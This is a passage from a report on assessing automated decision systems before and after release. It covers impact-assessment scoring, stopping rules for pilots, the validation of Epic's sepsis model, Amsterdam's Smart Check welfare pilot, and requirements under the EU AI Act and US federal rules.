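In a more recent example, Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approve the eligibility of some applicants. Officers still screen those applicants for other grounds of refusal, and only officers can refuse a visa. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the completed questionnaire and the published peer review.

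The system was assigned Level II, although the department rated its effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model never refuses anyone. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer, and the assessment gives little detail about which features the model uses or how the sorting affects processing. It mentions bias testing but repeatedly states that such material is not public.

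The peer review, by Canada's National Research Council, was more informative. It identified the model as a decision tree, explained how the developers handled the small number of refusals in the data, and endorsed retraining every three months. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

The researchers then compared these documents with what applicants say. They collected about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, of which about 5% concerned visitor visas. Some people described processing times that had grown from about 210 days to over 390. One was pregnant and wanted her parents there for the birth, but they had been refused a visa once. The researchers argue that the assessment misses the harm of waiting and uncertainty.

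The posts are weak evidence about the model because Reddit users are not typical applicants and the posts don't show whether the model lengthened anyone's wait. But a system that speeds up some applications could leave others waiting longer, and the department could have reported waiting times for both groups.

### Rating each right separately

Adding up points allows a low score in one area to offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 52 / 169, or 31%, which is Level II, while one with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would score 69%, which is Level III. Real systems are unlikely to match either example, but scores offset each other in the same way in less extreme cases.

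*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents a method for EU-funded research projects that avoids this by never producing a total. The method was written for the European Commission's ethics reviews and has one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers. It is advisory and creates no new obligations. Mantelero had earlier proposed elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

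Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) describes a method in which the assessor rates likelihood and severity for each right on four-level scales, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights. Catalonia's data protection authority released a free program in October 2026 that also assesses each right separately, using four risk indicators per right, according to Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026).

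The benefit agency could apply this approach to the right to housing assistance, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. The figures and ratings here are invented, and the levels are low, medium, high and very high.

1. *Describe the harm.* An investigator wrongly suspends a payment, the claimant falls behind on the rent and loses her home.
2. *Rate the likelihood.* Of 10,000 claimants who received the correct amount, the model wrongly flags 1,000. If investigators suspend one in five of these without opening the file, 200 people lose their payments. An appeal takes four months, so the agency rates the likelihood as high.
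3. *Rate the severity.* Losing a home is hard to reverse and affects the whole household, so the agency rates it as very high.
4. *Choose a measure and rate again.* The agency decides to continue every payment until an investigator has read the file and spoken to the claimant. It expects this to reduce wrongful suspensions to about 10 and lowers the likelihood to low. The severity stays very high, because an eviction is no less serious for being rare.
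5. *Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable*, and record who decided and why.

Suppose the agency also rates three other rights, such as the protection of personal data, and finds low severity for each. If it converted the levels to numbers from 1 to 4, the average severity would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75, which is below medium. Keeping the ratings separate leaves the risk of eviction visible.

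Separate ratings also have weaknesses. One assessor might rate the likelihood of 200 wrongful suspensions as high, while another might rate it as medium because the suspensions affect only 2% of these claimants. The agency should therefore report the estimate of 200 along with the label. Without a total score, no rule automatically requires a peer review or a minister's approval. Somebody has to decide how to respond to a low likelihood of a very severe harm, and a team that wants to launch may decide to do nothing.

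### The Commission's draft template

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form they will have to use, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the office has invited deployers to test the form on one of their own systems.

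The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1) of the Act, which asks a deployer to describe:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The article requires descriptions but not a score. Once the form is final, deployers will send the results to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. An official who reads that the benefit agency expects 10 wrongful suspensions a year can question that estimate much more easily than a risk level. But without scores, an official with hundreds of forms will struggle to tell which ones deserve attention.

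The quality of the descriptions in a questionnaire depends on the people who write them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to systematically assess or reduce its risks to fundamental rights (*FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI*). A form can remind them to write about wrongful suspensions, but they can't estimate how many to expect without testing the model and finding out what investigators do with its flags. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that organisations will be tempted to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist.

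### Whether a score is worth having

The best argument for scoring is that it uses a rule to match the amount of review to the risk. A government lacks the experts and time to review a tool that sorts letters as thoroughly as one that can stop a family's income. Without a rule, the project team would decide how much scrutiny its own system gets.

A common scale also makes systems comparable. A member of parliament could list every Level III system in the government and ask who approved each one. The score can help the team as well. An early description, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, says the aim was to show users exactly where they "accrue risk" and where they could reduce it.

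Self-assessment undermines some of these benefits. The people who answer the questions usually want the project to go ahead, and many answers call for judgment. Two departments with similar systems could reach different risk levels because one team was more candid. Peer review can correct this at Level II and above, but the department still selects the evidence and the reviewer.

A department can also earn many of the mitigation points for having a process, such as a procedure to test its data for bias, even if that procedure reveals a serious problem that nobody fixes. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that people looked for the bar they would need to meet, and said that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed". The benefit agency would need such a bar to know whether a gap of 5 percentage points in false positive rates is acceptable, but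 the questionnaire can establish only that somebody measured the gap.

A score of 53% is a sum of weights that officials chose, so it is less precise than it looks. The secretariat says the weights reflect how much risk each answer adds or removes, but it cites no data on actual harm. A score of 52% doesn't mean a system is twice as dangerous as one at 26%, and the difference between 50% and 51% may depend on how one person read one question.

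To test the scores, the government could have two teams separately complete the questionnaire for the same 20 systems and count how often they reach the same level. For systems already in use, researchers could compare each system's level with the share of its decisions later overturned on appeal. If Level III systems did no more harm than Level II systems, the weights would need changing.

Until somebody does this, a department would be wise to treat the level as a minimum and raise it for any single very severe harm. The benefit agency's 60 mitigation points would still bring its score down to Level II, but a human would still have to make the final decision because of the risk of eviction.

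## Trying the system out before full use

A model can pass every check on past cases and still cause harm or fail to help once staff start using it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that there is only slim or inconsistent evidence that automated decision systems improve social outcomes, regardless of how accurate the systems are.

### Why results on past cases can mislead

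The population a system assesses changes over time. A rent rise or a new eligibility rule, for example, can bring a benefit agency claimants unlike those in its files. Organisations also adopt measures that reduce risk, so a model trained on old outcomes may overestimate today's risk. If a court has begun texting people reminders of their hearings, fewer will fail to appear than its old records suggest.

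Staff may trust scores too much or ignore them. Stored data can't show which, because nobody had a score when they made those decisions.

Decisions also change outcomes, as in the earlier child-welfare example. If antibiotics given after an alert prevent sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

Even a perfect prediction may not say what to do. Raji and colleagues use the example of an umbrella. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take one, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep off rain. Organisations rarely know the effect of their decisions so well. Suppose a college can give extra advice to one of two students. Without it, the first has an 80% chance of dropping out and the second a 40% chance. With it, the chances are 78% and 20%. A model that predicts dropout puts the first student at the top of the list, but advice would help the second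 ten times as much. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a student who drops out, Y(0) for the outcome without advice and Y(1) for the outcome with it,

risk = E[Y(0) | X], and benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

Raji and colleagues accept that an organisation may want to help the people at highest risk first, but think it should choose this openly and not by default when it buys a tool. Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because the college can't see the same student's outcome both with and without advice. It has to compare similar students who did and didn't get advice. The effect of the system itself is also a difference between outcomes, the average when staff use it minus the average when they don't.

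### From stored data to a pilot

Four intermediate steps can reveal some of these problems before full use.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on later data | Whether accuracy is already falling as cases change | Changes still to come, and anything about staff |
| Test at another site | Whether the model depends on local habits or needs a different threshold | How staff at either site would use it |
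| Silent running | Missing or late data, the number of flags, errors on current cases | How staff respond, and what a flag does to a person |
| Limited pilot with a comparison group | Changes in decisions and outcomes | Rare harms, slow effects and habits that staff develop later |

For the first step, developers split the data by date. The benefit agency could train on claims up to the end of 2024 and test on those from 2025. A random split would mix claims from both periods and hide any decline in performance over time.

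In silent running, the system scores live cases and stores the scores where staff can't see them. The agency can then learn, for instance, that a field its developers relied on is usually blank when a claim arrives and is filled in a month later. It can also count the flags, which matters if it has investigators for 50 files a week and the model would send them 200. Because of the selective labels problem, the agency should also examine a random sample of the claims its investigators didn't open.

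A pilot needs a comparison group because other things change at the same time. New Jersey introduced a risk tool for pretrial decisions in 2017, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms by prosecutors. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University gives better evidence. In that trial, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, although this is the combined effect of the advisers and the data.

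In the simplest comparison, investigators see scores for a randomly chosen half of the claims. But investigators who learn from the scores what the model finds suspicious may start applying that knowledge to the other half, which would make the two halves look alike. The agency could avoid this by randomly assigning whole offices instead, but it would then need many more claims, because claims handled by the same office tend to have similar results.

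### Epic's sepsis model, tested late

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released its sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first independent validation came out in 2021, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. In that test, mentioned earlier, the model missed 67% of sepsis patients.

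*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined how Epic's model performed on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these patients, or 12%, had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it caught 183 whom doctors had not treated in time.

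Epic objected, citing its own analysis, in which the model caught more cases than a common scoring method while alerting for 27% fewer patients (Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Part of the disagreement was about the label. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Later tests elsewhere mostly supported Michigan's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and arrives at 65%, with very large differences between hospitals.

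A second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, found a reason why the model could appear accurate on stored data. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model was probably picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered. A hospital can check for this during silent running by counting only the scores that arrive before staff act.

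Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can adjust this version using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

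| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sepsis patient above another patient | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out because they had no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the second row shows why a hospital can't rely only on another site's tests. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count. Early scores are unreliable without one. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would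 develop in the next 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues compared the versions by letting the old one run silently after the new one took over the alerts. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study uses to define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, however, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study wasn't designed to show whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

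### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model much earlier in the process. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the case using code and documents from the city. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals by group, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

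When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected in one document that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article.

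The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual features. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects, the council objected to features such as year of birth, the lack of democratic control, and the use of so much personal data to find a few irregularities. It put the share of fraudulent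 applications at about 3%. The city removed age and some other features and continued the project.

For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do.

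| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch 30% more often, non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Roughly equal | Dutch more often |
| Sex | Women more often | Men 14% more often | Men still more often | Women 22% more often |

The first model looked better on the chosen measure than it might have on another. According to Lighthouse Reports, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. The second gap is wider because a smaller share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants in those data had done nothing wrong.

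The city reweighted the training data by nationality, which almost removed the gaps between nationalities. The reweighting did not address other groups, and the journalists found that the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot had finished, the city stated on its *Researchworthiness* page in the government's Algorithm Register that the model judged applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

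The city apparently checked the corrected model on the same applications that had exposed the bias. If so, the pilot was the corrected model's first test on new applications. A second silent run, on applications from later in 2022, would have taken little effort and might have revealed the next problem before it affected anyone.

In the pilot, the model screened almost 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023 (the sources disagree on the exact months), and this time its flags had consequences for applicants. According to the journalists, the city investigated more people than before, but each investigation was about as likely to find something. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often, as the caseworkers had.

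Lighthouse Reports can explain the number of flags. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of women and 10% of men. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of 4.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

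The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with during the pilot. The MIT Technology Review article says that a human reviewed the same applications. Both may be partly right, because the register describes an employee who checked each application after the model had labelled it. Such a check isn't an independent comparison if the employee knows the label. Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, saying that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account rests on more detailed figures, but when the city ran their tests, it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The accounts agree on the main point, which is that the city couldn't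 show that the model didn't discriminate.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, although the team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. He later said a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, even though its own test had found them to be biased.

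### Two readings of the case

On one reading, this is how assessment should work, because Amsterdam tried the idea on a limited number of people, measured the results and dropped it before it could do much harm. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) contrasts the project with earlier Dutch systems that had victimised innocent people. Lighthouse Reports notes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

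Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, draws the opposite conclusion. He says Amsterdam used every tool recommended for responsible AI and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. Before the pilot, he also argued that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

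Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that many of de Zwart's objections apply equally to caseworkers. The city also chose to go back to caseworkers, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, but she wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living.

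The pilot worked as a test of this model, but it is weak evidence that no such model could work, since it tried one model at one badly chosen threshold for a few months. No pilot could have settled de Zwart's main objection, because counting wrong flags can't determine whether a city should score its applicants at all. The Participation Council had answered that question in March 2022, a year before the pilot, and the city treated its answer as a list of features to remove. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

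### Writing the stopping rule first

Amsterdam's alderman stopped because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and no trial of any size can provide that certainty. But another 12 months without an agreed standard might have ended in the same argument. A stopping rule avoids both problems by specifying, before the trial begins, which results will end it and which will allow the system to go into use.

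The benefit agency might write this one for a pilot in which half of all claims, chosen at random, get a score.

| Measure | Limit | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended before anyone has read the file | A single case halts the trial | Daily |
| Share of correctly paid claimants investigated | No higher than among claims without a score | Halfway and at the end |
| Overpayments found per 100 investigations | Higher than among claims without a score | At the end |
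| Gap in wrongful investigations between disabled and other claimants | The whole margin of error is below 3 percentage points | At the end |

The limits determine the sample. Suppose investigators wrongly investigate 10% of correctly paid claimants in both groups, and there are four times as many other claimants as disabled ones. For an 80% chance of meeting the last limit, the number of correctly paid disabled claimants must be about

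n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9) × (1 + 1/4) / 0.03² = 980.

If disabled people make up a fifth of claimants and 80% of claims are correct, the agency needs about 6,100 scored claims, almost four times as many as in Amsterdam's whole pilot. An agency that can't run a trial of that size should either say beforehand that it will accept a wider margin or not run the trial.

Checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm. If the agency tests for a difference at the usual 5% level on 20 occasions, it has roughly a 25% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. It should therefore fix a few dates in advance and demand much stronger evidence at the early ones. These limits don't apply to the first measure in the table, where one case proves that a safeguard has failed.

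The rule also has to cover unclear results, which are common. The agency could allow one extension of fixed length and then treat a result that is still unclear as a failure. Without such a clause, a team that believes in its model can keep asking for more time.

Finally, the rule should name the person who applies it. That person shouldn't belong to the project team and must have the power to switch the system off. The agency should publish the rule before the trial, since a private rule is easy to change once the results come in.

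### The people in the trial

A pilot tests the model on people who didn't ask to take part and may need their payments to cover rent. The Participation Council raised this among its objections, writing that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". People gain little from a pilot that shows the model doesn't work, and even an investigation that clears them can delay a payment.

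One reply is that ordinary practice harms people too. If caseworkers wrongly flag more women than a new model would, keeping the model out of use also harms women. This argument is only as strong as the evidence from the earlier steps. Amsterdam's evidence, from its test on past applications, turned out to be wrong.

Another response is to limit the consequences of a flag. In Amsterdam, according to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much. These measures protect applicants against a wrongful refusal better than against a needless investigation, and the journalists found that investigations increased despite them.

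The benefit agency could go further by continuing every payment until an investigation is complete, capping the number of extra investigations, and having an outside reviewer read a sample of flagged files each week. Silent running carries less risk but still raises ethical problems. A hospital that records a high sepsis score and shows it to nobody may later have to explain this to the patient's family. It can reduce that risk by keeping the silent period short and its usual sepsis checks in place.

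Consent protects people less here than in medicine, where a patient who declines a trial normally still gets the standard treatment. Claimants may fear that refusing will look like guilt. If the agency lets people opt out, it should hide their choice from investigators and handle their claims in the usual way. It should also count the people who opt out, because if those most afraid of an investigation leave the trial, its results will no longer represent everyone the system would affect.

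## What the law requires before release and how far it is followed

Amsterdam tested its welfare model largely by choice. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require much of the same work. In the US, the federal government requires its own agencies to do assessments but opposes state laws that require companies to do them. The UK has no general law on the subject.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

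The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The list would almost certainly cover the housing-benefit agency's model. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk if it documents its reasons and registers the system. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exception.

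Most duties fall on the provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must:

1. identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate those risks, and any that could arise from foreseeable misuse;
3. remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards for the rest, and give deployers the information they need;
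4. test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand;
5. repeat the process throughout the system's life, using what monitoring reveals.

Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgement. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, the provider has to act if investigators might mistake a score for proof of fraud, because it can change the display or the instructions. Its duty probably does not cover the risk that the agency posts a suspension notice to an old address.

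Article 10 concerns data. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page addresses most of the data problems described earlier.

| Problem | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| The data measure the wrong thing | Set out its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure |
| Past decisions distorted the records | Examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and take measures against it |
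| A group has too few cases | Use "sufficiently representative" data, and identify gaps and ways to fill them |
| The data come from another setting | Take account of the place and circumstances in which deployers will use the system |

Under such a rule, the maker of the health-cost tool would have had to state that it used spending as a measure of medical need. That might have prompted somebody to check the assumption, but the article doesn't explicitly require a test. The phrase "sufficiently representative" is also vague, so a provider with 100 refugees in its test data could claim to meet the requirement. The European standard on bias might settle such questions, but it is still a draft.

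The deployer's main duty before release is to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* page limits this duty to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Its *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A company outside these groups that uses AI to choose staff therefore doesn't have to assess the effect on applicants' rights, although the system's provider still has duties under Articles 9 and 10.

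A deployer assesses the system before first using it and sends the results to a market surveillance authority, on the form that the Commission has published in draft. The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. Using the provider's assessment would save the benefit agency work, but that assessment could miss the lost letters because the provider doesn't know how the agency contacts claimants.

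An organisation can also become a provider without building a model. If the agency adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score claims, it takes on the provider's duties for that system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the chatbot's original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency should look for such a clause before signing a contract.

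### Why providers assess their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that the system complies with the Act. The provider does this without an outside body for every listed use except biometrics, such as face recognition, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. A provider of a biometric system can also choose this route if it has fully applied the relevant European standards.

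*Recital 125*, on the European Commission's website, explains that the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety and the risks here are different. This concern is reasonable, because a certifier who knows how to test lifts may not know how to detect label bias. But the limit leaves the first judgment to the company that wants to sell the product.

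The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether enough qualified assessors exist. The first will be hard to judge unless authorities inspect many self-assessed systems.

The 2026 amendments may help a little by letting national bodies that enforce discrimination law ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's documentation. The authority must supply it without undue delay, requesting it from the provider if necessary. An equality body could therefore read the results of a provider's bias tests, though the people affected can't.

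### The postponed dates

The duties for listed systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the dates.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

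The European Union says the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the system were late. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or at a final deadline if that came first. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council of member governments rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the standards could again be late.

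Under the exemption for older systems, a vendor that sells even one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid significant changes, including changes that would reduce bias.

Other legal duties still apply in the meantime, including carrying out a data protection impact assessment. The amendments let a deployer reuse relevant parts of that assessment in the later rights assessment.

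### Using sensitive data to find bias

Some tests for bias need data that EU law restricts. These "special categories" include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use these data where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. They must meet all six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
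- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

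Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems, may use such data under the same conditions if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article permits this work but doesn't require it of them.

The Commission had proposed the looser test of "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities urged a strict limit in January 2026, as National Law Review reports, and the legislators adopted one. The caution is understandable, because a list of benefit claimants by ethnicity or disability would be dangerous if it were misused.

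The conditions could also hinder good testing. Several agencies might want to pool their claims to test a small group, such as disabled women under 25, but the ban on access by other parties seems to stop them from sharing disability data under this article. The deletion rule could make it harder to repeat a test on the same people when the provider updates the model. Agencies could probably still test separately and combine their error counts, provided the counts don't identify anybody.

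### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for federal agencies. This White House budget office memorandum, known as M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to housing and government services.

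"A principal basis" is narrower than "materially influences". A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but an agency could argue that a fraud score only starts an inquiry and that the investigator's findings are the basis for stopping a payment. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model or data, the agency has to query the system and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. This makes the paired tests described earlier an obvious choice. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers:

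- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data and their fitness for the purpose;
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and measures against them;
- costs, and a schedule for reassessment;
- comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help to develop the system;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

Other requirements include monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

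### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on questions to 28 agencies and on the lists of AI uses that agencies publish.

| Agency | Situation after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
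| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one use, and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but its list showed no completed independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, and had not met all the requirements for another |
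| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated list |

The missing departments include some of the most consequential users, such as Homeland Security, whose agents photograph people with an app that identifies them by face recognition. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but agencies had had a year's notice, and similar rules had existed since March 2024.

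Some of the reclassifications may be correct. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a use also removes the duty to test it, so agencies have the same incentive as under Canada's questionnaire, where one point can move a system to a lower level. The Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

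The withdrawals are the clearest sign that the deadline mattered, although it is unclear from the reporting whether the withdrawn systems had failed a test or agencies hadn't finished the paperwork. Completed fields are weak evidence of a good assessment, because Veterans Affairs could fill in all nine for a system that reads breast scans without comparing its error rates between groups of patients.

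### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it.

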